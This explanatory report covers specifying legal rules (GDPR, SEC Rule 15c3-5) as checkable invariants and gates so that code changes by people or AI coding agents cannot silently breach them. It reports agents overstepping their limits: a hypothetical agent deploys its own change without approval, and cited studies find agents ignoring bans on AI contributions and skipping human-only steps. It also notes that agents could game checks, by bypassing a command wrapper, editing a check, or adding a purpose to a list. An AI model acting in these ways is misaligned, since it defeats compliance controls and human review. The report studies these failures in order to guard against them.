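# Specifying legal and regulatory constraints so that automated code changes cannot silently violate them

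## How a code change can break a legal rule unnoticed

Software that stores customer records, places trades or controls machinery has to comply with laws such as data protection statutes, financial regulations and safety rules. Engineers change this software often, and AI systems now write some of the changes and, in some companies, also deploy them. A change can do what its author wanted and pass every test, yet still put the company in breach of a *legal rule*, meaning a requirement as a statute, regulation or regulator states it. A *silent violation* is a breach that raises no error, fails no existing test and that nobody notices. To prevent one, people have to restate the legal rule in a form that a program can check, and place the check where a change cannot bypass it.

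One of the costliest failures of this sort predates AI coding tools, and people made every change involved. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software deployment. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm.

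Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. One of its features, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function earlier in the router's sequence and did not retest Power Peg. The move left Power Peg unable to stop once a parent order was filled, which did no harm as long as nothing called it.

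In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes/no marker) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. On 1 August seven servers handled the retail orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in over 4 million executions in 154 stocks. While trying to stop the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started on those as well.

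From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them as they came in. The market opened at 9:30 with the fault still in place. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to keep controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access.

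The SEC found that Knight's controls had fallen short of the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the router sent the runaway orders that caused the loss. The breach had gone unnoticed. Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm against the rule and concluded that it complied, but the assessment consisted largely of listing existing controls and confirming that they worked, which could not reveal missing ones. The runaway orders then broke two further rules unrelated to the retail programme. Many of the orders were short sales, which Knight marked as "long" and for which it had not located shares to borrow.

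### From a legal rule to an invariant

A code change reaches a running system through a *pipeline*, a series of automated steps. After an author edits a working copy of the code, the pipeline builds it and runs the tests. Someone then merges the change into the shared version, which the pipeline deploys to the servers. A *gate* is any step that can block a change, or block an action once the system is running.

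A *coding agent* is an AI system that edits code or configuration and may also merge and deploy it. In practice, such agents interpret requirements, inspect the existing code, choose tools, modify files, and add tests or outside libraries (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, 2026). The same request can produce a different patch on each run, so a company learns little about the next change from approving the last one and has to judge each result separately.

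For regulated software, Mandl and colleagues propose letting an agent work freely on a copy and fixing in advance the conditions its result must meet to become the official version. They ran no experiment, but they give the example of an agent that adds a check of international bank account numbers to a payment service under seven conditions. For instance, the service must reject invalid numbers with a set error code, existing tests must still pass, and the change may add libraries only from an approved list. An agent that adds an unapproved library fails even if its code works, while two agents that write quite different code can both pass. The requirement does not specify whether account numbers in lowercase letters are valid, so one accepted version may take them and another refuse them, and no condition covers the difference. Likewise, a change can break a legal rule unnoticed if nobody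 has written a condition for that rule.

Writing the condition takes several restatements, as the market access rule illustrates. This legal rule requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed a preset capital threshold. A *control* is a measure that an organisation adopts to meet a legal rule, in this case a firm-wide exposure limit linked automatically to order entry. A *checkable rule* is the legal rule or control restated so that a program can decide from recorded facts whether it holds. Here, the checkable rule is that no order may leave the router if it would take the firm's total exposure above the limit. A checkable rule is an *invariant* if it must hold in every state the system can reach, before and after any change, including when one of eight servers is running old code.

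Knight got part of the way along this chain. The unwanted positions piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any automated control on the firm's overall exposure. The firm's main risk monitor showed positions only after execution, fell behind when volume was high, and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the market open, but Knight had no gate that could block an order.

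### Three kinds of silent violation

The simplest kind is a **missing control**. A new or altered component lacks a safeguard that the legal rule requires, and the tests pass because they exercise only the code that exists. Knight had controls against erroneous orders in the systems that fed SMARS, but none at the router's exit to compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, a gap that would remain even if every upstream control worked perfectly.

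A **changed dependency** is harder to see in review. The author alters something that other code or another control relies on, and the damage appears somewhere the author never edited. The 2005 move of the counting function is an example. The SEC's order indicates that Knight moved the function to use it in another application, and in doing so disabled the stop in Power Peg. Someone who read only the edited lines could easily have found nothing wrong. The fault did not matter until seven years later, when a second change reused an old flag.

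When **data are reused for a new purpose**, the code may be correct and every technical safeguard in place. The fault is that the new use doesn't match the purpose the data were collected for, and nothing in the program shows this unless someone has recorded that purpose. Knight had a similar accident in October 2011, though the data were not personal and the SEC did not treat it as a breach of purpose. After a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, one trading desk kept using the test data to generate live quotes on Monday morning, at a cost of nearly $7.5 million. That loss drew attention to the mistake, but a company that reuses personal data unlawfully may lose nothing and see no symptom, so this kind of violation seems the most likely of the three to go unnoticed.

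### Where a check can act

A check can act at four points in the life of a change, and it has different facts available at each.

At the **instruction**, before any code exists, the company can tell the author or the agent which rules apply. This may prevent a mistake but cannot block one that is made anyway. At the **merge**, a gate can examine the changed code and run tests against it. In 2005, Knight skipped a retest of Power Peg that belonged at this stage. But a merge gate does not check what is installed on the servers. Knight's new code in 2012 could have passed every test at the merge, because it worked on every server where Knight had installed it.

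At deployment, a gate can check that the code about to run is what the company meant to install, and that it is on the right servers. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a simple double-check could have caught the missed server and prevented the incident. At runtime, a check runs on real orders and data, including combinations that no tester thought of. Comparing outgoing with incoming orders would have caught the problem. The 97 emails might have done so too, if Knight had included them in its monitoring.

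Checks that run later can use more facts but leave less time to act on them. A runtime check that only reports violations is of limited value when the system sends millions of orders in 45 minutes. Mandl and colleagues decide when to check based on the consequences, so effects that nobody can undo or compensate for may need a check before they happen, even if other checks follow. Disclosures of personal data are often irreversible in this way, because people who have read the data still know it after the copy is deleted.

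### The customer export example

Suppose an online retailer with customers across the EU and a staff of 600 wants to know why people stop buying. A manager asks a coding agent to make customer data available to the analysts. The agent writes a job that copies the whole customer table into a new analytics store every night and keeps every dated copy. The agent merges the change itself, and the pipeline deploys it. The job finishes on time, the row counts match, all existing tests pass, and the analysts have their figures the next morning.

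The export could break five of the retailer's rules. Four of them come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016).

| Rule | In plain words | Legal source | What the nightly copy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Every store of customer data must encrypt it | GDPR Article 32(1)(a), security of processing | Writes to a store that has encryption switched off |
| R2 | Nobody may use the data for an undeclared purpose | GDPR Article 5(1)(b), purpose limitation | Supplies an analysis that customers never heard about |
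| R3 | Erased people must disappear from every store within 30 days | GDPR Articles 17 and 12(3), erasure and time limits | Keeps old copies in a store that the deletion program does not know |
| R4 | Someone other than the author must approve each change | No GDPR article; the SEC's reading of Rule 15c3-5(b) is a model | Goes live on the agent's own approval |
| R5 | Only necessary data may leave the customer table | GDPR Article 5(1)(c), data minimisation | Copies every column, birth dates and phone numbers included |

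R1 and R4 are cases of a missing control. R2 and R5 come from reuse, because which columns are necessary depends on what they are used for. R3 is a case of a changed dependency. The retailer's deletion program works through a list of data stores that was complete when an engineer wrote it. The agent did not change that program, which still runs every day and reports success, but the program now misses a data store. When it deletes a customer's data today, that data remains in every earlier nightly copy.

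All five differ in some way from the text of the law. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk and lists encryption as one possible measure, so R1 is a control the retailer chose. R2 is stricter than the GDPR, which permits further use compatible with the original purpose and treats statistical purposes as compatible if certain safeguards are in place. A lawyer might well defend the analysts' work on that ground, but R2 would still forbid it until the company declared the purpose.

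The 30 days in R3 are also the retailer's own figure. Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", and Article 12(3) gives the company one month to tell the person what it has done, with up to two further months for complex or numerous requests. For a request made on 10 February, the one-month limit falls on 10 March, 28 days later in most years, so a program that replied on day 30 would be late.

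Of the five, R4 has the least support in the law cited here. Rule 15c3-5 applies only to brokers with market access, so it does not cover the retailer, and the provisions at issue in the Knight case do not mention a second approver. The SEC faulted Knight for deploying code without a second person's review because its controls as a whole were not reasonably designed. Other laws require approvals at other kinds of company, but for this retailer R4 is good practice that management has made compulsory.

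The GDPR wording behind R1, R2, R3 and R5 is still in force as of early December 2026, although the EU has been revising the GDPR. The "omnibus" that became law in July, Regulation 2026/1744, amends the AI Act and two other regulations but not the GDPR, as explained in the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

A separate and wider Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change the GDPR but has not been adopted. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Parliament has yet to settle its position, and its talks have paused over a split in the largest political group, according to *Digital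 Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. If an exported copy without names could fall outside the term "personal data", the four GDPR-based rules might stop applying to it, even if none of the articles in the table changed.

One amendment to the GDPR is close to taking effect. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains the text that negotiators agreed in June, which changes Articles 4, 30(5), 40 and 42. It mainly affects the record of processing activities, where an organisation writes down what it does with personal data and why. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees would have to keep that record only for processing that is likely to pose a high risk, or that forms a core activity for which they need a data protection officer. Parliament voted for the change in late November, as Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reported, but the Council had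 not yet formally adopted it when the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) appeared on 27 November.

The amendment doesn't change the purpose limitation behind R2, but it could remove a record that a check of R2 relies on. A program needs a list of declared purposes to decide whether a use is undeclared, and the record of processing is the obvious source. With 600 staff, the retailer might lawfully stop keeping that record for its ordinary customer data. Its privacy notice would still have to state the purposes, but in prose written for customers, so someone would have to maintain a separate list for the program to read.

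## Putting the rule in the coding agent's instructions

The easiest way to apply a legal rule to a coding agent is to tell the agent about it. The retailer could add a sentence such as "encrypt every store that holds customer data" to the prompt, which is the request for a single task. It could also put the sentence in an *instruction file*, a text file that is stored with the code and that the agent reads at the start of each session. Either takes minutes and needs no new software. The retailer would still need to know how much more often the agent complies as a result, and which rules it still breaks.

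### One sentence about SOC 2

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) measured the effect of such a sentence on three Anthropic models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. SOC 2 is a standard, not a law, that auditors use to examine how a company protects the data it handles. Its objectives, called the Trust Services Criteria, don't prescribe technical measures. One covers restricting and encrypting data in transmission, for example, and another covers disposing of confidential information. The company and its auditor decide which measures are good enough, so there is no official checklist for code.

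The researchers therefore wrote their own, with 12 to 15 yes-or-no items per task, each tied to one criterion. Most items check whether a control is present, and the rest check whether the code avoids a particular insecure act. Each model wrote a tool for storing files in Amazon's S3 cloud service, a login service, a database configuration, and a handler for uploaded files that also collects names and email addresses. It did each task twice, first from a prompt that didn't mention security and then from the same prompt plus one sentence stating that the data was sensitive and the code was subject to SOC 2, which produced 24 programs in total. The table gives the share of items satisfied, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

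| Task | Neutral prompt | With the SOC 2 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| File storage tool | 47–50% | 87–100% |
| Upload handler | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| Database configuration | 77–88% | 100% |
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |

The paper's headline gain of 23 to 50 percentage points excludes the login service, which hardly improved, and Opus 5's database configuration, which gained 12 points. Even so, a one-sentence instruction greatly improved the code where it had been weakest. The models could evidently apply most of the missing controls but had not done so without the instruction.

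Under the neutral prompt, the models tended to leave out protections that took extra steps the task did not need. All of them hashed passwords (stored them in scrambled form) unasked, because programmers normally write logins that way. They also encrypted the database, since the configuration format lists encryption among the settings a programmer sees anyway. In the storage tool, however, two commands are enough to create a store and upload a file. Securing the store takes four more, and omitting them causes no error. The retailer's agent could have left encryption off in the analytics store for the same reason.

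This explanation is a hypothesis, because the researchers reached it after seeing the results of only four tasks. They had expected infrastructure code to do badly in general, and predicted 40 to 60% for the database configuration. The storage tool's low score is also partly an artefact, because Amazon now encrypts new S3 stores and blocks public access to them by default. Counting those two controls as present raises the two older models' scores from 47% to 60%.

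Some controls were still missing even with the SOC 2 sentence. None of the six login services had a hook for multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity) or a way to close the accounts of people who leave. They also failed a check on cookie security settings, which is debatable because they used tokens and set no cookies. The researchers conclude that an instruction must name each of these controls. A general instruction to comply with the GDPR would probably have the same weakness at the retailer. It might prompt the agent to encrypt the new store, but the agent could hardly infer from it that a deletion program elsewhere relies on a list of stores.

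### When a checker only matches text

The neutral prompts also led to some dangerous code. The researchers first searched the 16 programs by the two older models for four kinds of insecure behavior and found none. After adding five more kinds, they found three defects in the same files. One upload handler exposed a debugging tool that an attacker could use to run any code. That handler and another let anyone download other people's documents, and the second also listed every stored name and email address. The versions written with the SOC 2 sentence had none of these defects.

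The first round of scoring used text patterns, a common way to scan code for compliance. As a check, a separate AI model graded the same 16 programs by what the code does, without being told which model had written them. The two methods disagreed on 27 of 216 judgments, and the pattern scorer was harsher in 21 of those. It failed a backup period because the code stored the number in a variable, although the default was an acceptable 30 days. It also reported an open network connection in code written to reject open connections.

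A false pass is more worrying, and the scorer produced at least one. Opus 5's database configuration had a setting that skips the final backup when someone deletes the database. A condition elsewhere in the file turned this setting on everywhere except in production, and the default environment was "dev", so anyone who deleted a database created with the default values would lose its contents. The scorer passed the item because it checked for the literal value "true" beside the setting, and the file had a reference to the condition there instead.

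The researchers caught this only because they rechecked Opus 5's passes by hand. For the two older models, they rechecked a pass only if the AI grader disagreed with it, so more false passes may remain. They did not test the rule engines that companies use in production, some of which compute a configuration's final values before checking it.

The study's main limitation is that each model did each task only once per prompt, so a difference of one or two items between models may be chance. All the models come from one company, and nobody ran the programs to see whether the controls worked. The models started in an empty folder, with no secure code to imitate. The study comes from Vanta, a compliance software company that also offers an instruction file generated from SOC 2 controls. The researchers plan to test that file but have not yet done so, and their results apply only to a sentence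 in the prompt.

### How often agents follow instruction files

Instruction files usually have names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of the two in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active software projects. Few of these files seem to include much about security, let alone law. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files and classified a sample of 332 by content. Testing came up in 75.9% of the sample and security in 14.8%. The study did not examine whether agents obeyed the files, but several later studies have.

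Agents often fail to follow even a trivial instruction. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions to test whether the agent Claude Code would follow an instruction to begin every function (a self-contained block of code) with a fixed comment. The comment never appeared without the instruction, and appeared in 55 to 82% of functions with it, depending on the model. Compliance did not detectably change with the length of the instruction file (25 or 500 lines), the instruction's position in it, or whether a second file contradicted it. Compliance varied more with the task. One model complied in 84% of functions when it wrote a new button and in 45% when it modified an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each further function in a session, although McMillan noticed this only while analysing the data.

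*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents follow their instructions in real projects. A language model wrote a small checking script for each instruction, and the scripts were run on code changes that agents had made. Of the 2,053 instructions that could be checked, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant change and 37.3% in none. These figures are rough, because half the instructions had three relevant changes or fewer, and only 71.3% of the scripts in a sample tested what the instruction asked for. Security instructions were among the hardest to check, with 48 of 99 yielding a usable script, compared with 62.9% of instructions overall. If agents do follow most instructions either always or never, a company cannot assume that each of its rules works most of the time, because some may never work.

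Compliance depends heavily on the kind of rule. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the written policies of 12 open-source projects into 823 checkable rules and gave four models 500 tasks. The agents complied with about 57% of the applicable rules when they had to look them up online, and about 66% when the rules were in a local file. Even without the file, they followed rules on programming style around 84% of the time, presumably because such rules match their habits. They followed the projects' rules on AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, only 15 to 21% of the time without the file and 27 to 31% with it. This resembles the SOC 2 result, where the models were most reliable on controls that programmers routinely add.

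Agents comply least with rules that require them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on projects that restrict contributions by AI. Unprompted, the agents opened the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 runs, and none declined to contribute to a project that banned AI contributions. When the instruction file quoted the ban, only one agent declined, in 3 of 30 runs. In 37 runs on projects that required a human to carry out a particular step, no agent left that step to a human unprompted.

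Yang and colleagues then told agents which clause they had broken and asked them to fix their work. After this message, agents ran the skipped checks in 90 to 100% of cases and added a truthful disclosure in 55 to 97%, but they withdrew banned work in at most 23%. At the retailer, R2 and R4 also require the agent to hold back work. To obey R2, the agent would have to refuse the export until someone declared its purpose. To obey R4, it would have to finish the code and then wait for someone else's approval.

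A rule may also conflict with what the user has asked for. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) describes a small experiment in which four agents received an instruction file with one rule that called for an extra safeguard against duplicate requests and another that told them to do exactly what the task asked. The tasks did not mention the safeguard, and three agents left it out while one added it. The retailer's agent is in a similar position when the manager requests customer data, and it will copy the whole table if it gives priority to the task.

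### Turning the instruction file into checks

Feedback that names the broken rule works better than the rule alone, at least when the fix is to add something. A company would need to produce this feedback automatically. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that generates executable checks from an existing instruction file.

ContextCov first splits the file into single instructions and records the headings above each one. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and "Testing", it applies only to backend tests, so a language model rewrites it as a full sentence that says so. The model then sorts the instructions by what a check must inspect: the commands an agent runs, the code it writes, how parts of the program depend on each other, or a design principle that takes judgement. An AI coding tool writes a short program to check each instruction in the first three groups. ContextCov makes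 sure that the program runs, then saves it where developers can read, correct or disable it.

ContextCov checks commands by putting a wrapper in front of tools such as the package installer npm. The wrapper blocks a forbidden command and displays the rule. Other checks examine the parsed structure of the code, or a map of which parts of the program use which others, and report violations to the agent so that it can fix them. A language model judges whether the code follows the design principles, but it can only issue warnings. ContextCov interprets ambiguous instructions strictly, so it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on other package installers everywhere.

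Sharma tried the tool on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source projects, for which it generated 788 checks. When agents had only the instruction file, 67.0% of their finished changes were free of violations, compared with 88.3% when they had the checks and up to five rounds of correction. The remaining violations all concerned the code itself, not commands or dependencies. Agents with the checks also fixed slightly more bugs, 57.3% against 53.0%.

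The comparison is biased towards ContextCov, because the same checks gave the agents feedback and then counted the violations. A language model also wrote the experiment's instruction files from the projects' documentation, and real files may be vaguer. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code and judged 82.8% of them genuine. The review could not measure how many violations the checks had missed, which matters more for preventing silent violations.

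ContextCov is meant for agents that make honest mistakes. An agent could avoid the wrapper by calling a program by its full path, or weaken a check if it has permission to edit the file.

### What an instruction can guarantee

An instruction takes almost no effort to add and can make breaches rarer, but it cannot guarantee that any particular change complies. Newer models may well follow instructions more reliably than the ones in these studies. But even if an agent obeyed a rule in 99% of cases, a company that made 200 relevant changes a year could expect two breaches, and it could not tell from the instruction which changes they were.

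Instructions seem to work best when they name something specific for the agent to add. For the customer export, the retailer could write "switch on encryption in every new store" for R1 and "add every new store to the deletion program's list" for R3. For R5, a list of permitted columns would be safer than an instruction to copy only necessary data, which leaves the agent to decide what is necessary. Instructions are weakest for R2 and R4, which depend on the agent stopping, so the retailer needs a gate for those rules that the agent cannot pass on its own.

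## Turning a legal provision into a checkable rule

Few legal provisions are written in a form that a program can check. Article 17 of the GDPR grants a right to erasure on some grounds and with some exceptions, but it does not mention databases, backups or nightly copies. Before a program can check R3, someone has to decide what Article 17 requires of the retailer's systems and write that decision down precisely.

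### From the article to the formula

The translation has seven steps: select a provision, choose an interpretation, name a control, identify the recorded facts, write the predicate, attach the exceptions, and link the result back to the article.

In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois selected provisions from the regulation's 99 articles by excluding those addressed to governments and regulators and those on how a company organises itself, such as the duty to appoint a data protection officer. They also excluded articles on the content of messages, because a log can show that a company sent a privacy notice but not that the notice was accurate. Most of the remaining articles require one observable action to come before or after another. For example, a deletion must follow a request.

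Article 32, the source of R1, is among the articles they set aside, because no single action in a log amounts to adequate security. A program can check R1 by reading the encryption setting of a store, but a specialist still has to judge whether encryption is enough to satisfy Article 32.

Interpretation matters just as much for R3, because companies disagree about what erasure covers. *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, is based on answers from 764 organisations. Some of them closed a customer's account but kept the data, and many left backups out of the erasure without giving a reason. The retailer takes the strict view that no data store may still hold a record about the customer, dated copies included. Its control for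 R3 is the deletion program.

Legal terms rarely appear in a log, so the next step is to find recorded facts that correspond to them. In the log of a foundation that awards grants, Arfelt and colleagues counted the entry "application received" as consent, because applicants could not submit the form without ticking a consent box. Only someone who knew the form could make that connection. If a later change removed the box, the log entry would look the same and the check would keep passing.

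To check R3, the retailer needs the time of each request, a list of all its data stores, and the result of searching each one for the customer's records. The list should come from the cloud provider's inventory. If the check used the deletion program's own list, it would miss the same data store the program misses.

A *predicate* is a statement about particular things that is either true or false, such as "store s holds data about customer u". Writing one involves small choices that can change the result. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) formalises an EU limit on drivers' daily driving time, and must first choose a unit of time. The paper uses whole hours to keep the example simple, although it notes that minutes would suit the regulation. With a nine-hour limit and times rounded down, a driver could drive for nine hours and 50 minutes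 and still pass.

The last step, linking the rule to its article, can be as simple as a naming convention. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained people encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. The file for section 40 was called CA_s40.tp, and an asterisk marked any term that needed human interpretation.

If every rule lists the articles it depends on, a program can compare the lists with each new amending law and reopen the rules that match. The lists have to include indirect sources, such as Article 30(5) for R2, because a search for R2's own article, 5(1)(b), would miss the pending amendment on records of processing.

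### R1 to R4 as formulas

Several groups that formalise the GDPR use *metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL). It is "first-order" because its formulas can refer to every store or to some person, "temporal" because they can refer to earlier and later moments, and "metric" because they can measure the time between those moments. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any statement.

| Symbol | Meaning |
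|---|---|
| ALWAYS φ | φ holds now and at every later moment |
| FORALL x. φ | φ holds for every x |
| EXISTS x. φ | φ holds for at least one x |
| φ AND ψ | both φ and ψ hold |
| NOT φ | φ does not hold |
| φ IMPLIES ψ | if φ holds, so does ψ |
| ONCE φ | φ holds now or held at some earlier moment |
| φ SINCE ψ | ψ held at some moment, and φ has held ever since |
| EVENTUALLY[0,30d] φ | φ will hold at some moment between now and 30 days from now |

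R1 is a *state invariant*, the simplest form, because a program can check it by looking at a single moment:

```
ALWAYS FORALL s. customer_store(s) IMPLIES encrypted(s)
```

Here s is any data store, customer_store(s) means that s is meant to hold customer data, and encrypted(s) means that encryption is on for s. The analytics store breaks R1 because it is meant to hold customer data and its encryption is off.

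An *ordering rule* requires one event to come before another. The standard example is consent before processing, which Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design*, express in symbols equivalent to these:

```
ALWAYS FORALL u, d, p.
  (use(d, p) AND personal_data(d, u)) IMPLIES
    ((NOT revoke_consent(u, p)) SINCE give_consent(u, p))
```

If a program uses data d for purpose p, and d is about user u, then u must have consented to p and not revoked that consent since. With ONCE give_consent(u, p) in the last line, a consent that the user revoked years ago would still count. R2 has the same structure, with the retailer's declaration in place of consent:

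```
ALWAYS FORALL c, p.
  use(c, p) IMPLIES
    ((NOT withdrawn(c, p)) SINCE declared(c, p))
```

In this formula, c is a category of data, such as purchase history, and p is again a purpose. The predicates declared(c, p) and withdrawn(c, p) mark the moments when the retailer adds p to its list of purposes for c and when it removes p from that list.

Software could satisfy either formula while defeating its purpose. Basin and colleagues point out that a program enforcing the consent rule could record a consent whenever it processes data, so they classify consent as an event that the program may observe but never create. A coding agent could similarly satisfy R2 by adding "analytics" to the list of purposes, so the retailer must prevent the agent from editing that list.

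SINCE can also leave a loophole. Arfelt and colleagues' formula for the right to object allows a company to use data if nobody has objected since the company last claimed a legal ground. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR*, noticed that a company could override any objection by claiming the same ground again, and rewrote the formula so that an objection stands.

R3 is a *deadline rule*:

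```
ALWAYS FORALL u.
  erasure_due(u) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30d]
    (FORALL s. customer_store(s) IMPLIES NOT holds(s, u))
```

The predicate erasure_due(u) is true at the moment the retailer receives an erasure request from customer u that it must grant, and holds(s, u) is true when store s contains data about u. The formula requires that, at some moment within 30 days of the request, no store contains data about u. This works only if holds(s, u) stays true for as long as the data is in the store. If holds(s, u) were true only at the moment the store wrote the data, it would be false a moment later, and the retailer could satisfy the formula without deleting anything.

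R4 is another ordering rule, with a condition on who acts:

```
ALWAYS FORALL v.
  deploy(v) IMPLIES
    EXISTS b. ((ONCE approve(v, b)) AND NOT author(v, b))
```

Here v is one exact version of the code, deploy(v) means that the pipeline deploys it, approve(v, b) means that b approves it, and author(v, b) means that b wrote some of it. The formula above requires an approver who wrote none of the code. A more obvious wording, that every author needs an approver who is a different person, would let two people who wrote a change together approve each other's work. A second AI agent could still be the approver under the formula, so if the retailer wants a human, it has to add a predicate for that.

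The customer export breaks R4 at deployment, and R1 and R2 on the first night. R3 takes longer. If a customer asks for erasure on the fifth day, the formula doesn't become false until the thirty-fifth, by which time the store holds a month of copies. The retailer can get an earlier warning from an invariant about the control:

```
ALWAYS FORALL s. customer_store(s) IMPLIES on_deletion_list(s)
```

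This formula does not establish that deletion works, but a gate can check it before the new store receives any data.

### Where the 30 days come from

The 30 days in R3 are the retailer's reading of "without undue delay", but formalisations of the GDPR often use the same figure. They take the one-month limit for replying to a request, apply it to the erasure itself and round it to 30 days. Arfelt and colleagues do this, as do Basin and colleagues, who write the limit as 2,592,000 seconds.

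Hublet and colleagues offer two versions in *Enforcing the GDPR*. The "zealous" one erases data as soon as the request arrives, and the "lazy" one waits for a chosen number of days, up to 30. They suggest that the zealous version may be closest to the spirit of "without undue delay" but leave the question open. Any number from 0 to 30 gives an equally valid formula, so choosing one requires a legal judgement. Regulators have not settled the question either, since the EDPB lists the meaning of "without undue delay" for backups as a possible subject for further guidance. R3 should therefore record who chose 30 days and why.

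Even the one-month limit takes care to calculate. National Law Review's *Subject Access Requests* (2019) explains that the UK regulator counts from the day a request arrives, so the response to a request received on 3 September is due on 3 October. The law firm Claeys & Engels adds that a deadline falling on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day, and that the period starts only after any necessary identity check. Both sources discuss requests for access to data, which have the same one-month limit.

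To follow these details exactly, the retailer would need a calendar of public holidays and a record of identity checks. It could instead set a limit of 28 days, the length of the shortest month. A rule slightly stricter than the law is often easier to check, and here the retailer would lose at most a few days. The limit still wouldn't determine whether 28 days is an undue delay.

### A credit limit worked with numbers

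State invariants can involve arithmetic. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. For a limit on each customer, the formula is:

```
ALWAYS FORALL o, k.
  (send(o) AND customer(o, k)) IMPLIES
    exposure(k) + value(o) <= limit(k)
```

Here o is an order, send(o) means the broker sends it to an exchange, and customer(o, k) means it comes from customer k. The function exposure(k) gives the amount k already has at risk, value(o) gives the most the new order could add to that amount, and limit(k) gives the limit the broker has set for k.

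Suppose the limit is $5,000,000. The customer has bought shares for $3,200,000 and has unfilled orders for another $1,100,000, so the exposure is $4,300,000. An order for 10,000 shares at up to $60 each would raise it to $4,900,000, which is within the limit, so the order goes out. The next order, for 3,000 shares at up to $50 each, would bring the total to $5,050,000, so the gate blocks it. An order for 2,000 shares at the same price would bring the total to exactly $5,000,000 and pass.

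The result depends on how the broker defines exposure. If the broker counted only completed purchases, the gate would have let the refused order through, and the customer would have exceeded the limit once all the orders were filled.

The gate must also check an order and add it to the exposure in a single step that no other server can interrupt. Otherwise, two servers could both read an exposure of $4,300,000, and one could then approve an order for $600,000 while the other approves one for $500,000. Each order passes on its own, but together they bring the total to $5,400,000, which is over the limit.

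The formula does not test whether $5,000,000 is a sensible limit for this customer. If a program could raise the limit whenever an order was too large, every order would pass.

### Rules with exceptions

Article 17(3) lists five exceptions to the right to erasure. One covers data that a company must legally keep, which for a retailer would typically include invoices needed for tax. In MFOTL, the retailer would have to write each exception into the definition of erasure_due and edit that definition whenever the law added another.

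Classical logic requires this because it is *monotonic*, meaning that a new fact can never cancel a conclusion. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) explains that many legal conclusions are *defeasible*, which means they hold given what is known now but fail if an exception turns out to apply.

*Defeasible deontic logic* treats exceptions as separate rules ("deontic" refers to obligations, permissions and prohibitions). Witt and colleagues' coders used a version of it called Turnip, in which the retailer's example would look like this:

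```
gdpr_17_1:  validRequest    => [O] eraseRecord
gdpr_17_3b: legalDutyToKeep => [E] eraseRecord
gdpr_17_3b >> gdpr_17_1
```

The name before each colon identifies the rule. The arrow => means "normally leads to", [O] means the retailer must do something, and [E] means it is exempt. The last line gives the exception priority over the general rule. Only the first rule applies to a customer's delivery address, so the retailer must erase it. Both rules apply to last month's invoice, but the second takes priority, so the retailer doesn't have to erase it.

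Without the last line, the logic would reach no conclusion about the invoice, because two applicable rules conflict and neither is stronger. The retailer has to decide in advance what its deletion program does in that case, and who may record that a legal duty exists. The EDPB found that some organisations applied exceptions automatically instead of assessing each case. Arfelt and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the exceptions out and having a human decide which requests are valid.

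The logic can also express what a company owes after a breach, by chaining obligations so that the second applies only if the company has violated the first. Temporal logic handles order and deadlines well, but it has no built-in notion of obligation, permission or compensation. *Linear temporal logic*, a simpler relative of MFOTL, seems to be the most popular language for compliance rules, according to *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), but researchers still debate whether temporal logic suits the task.

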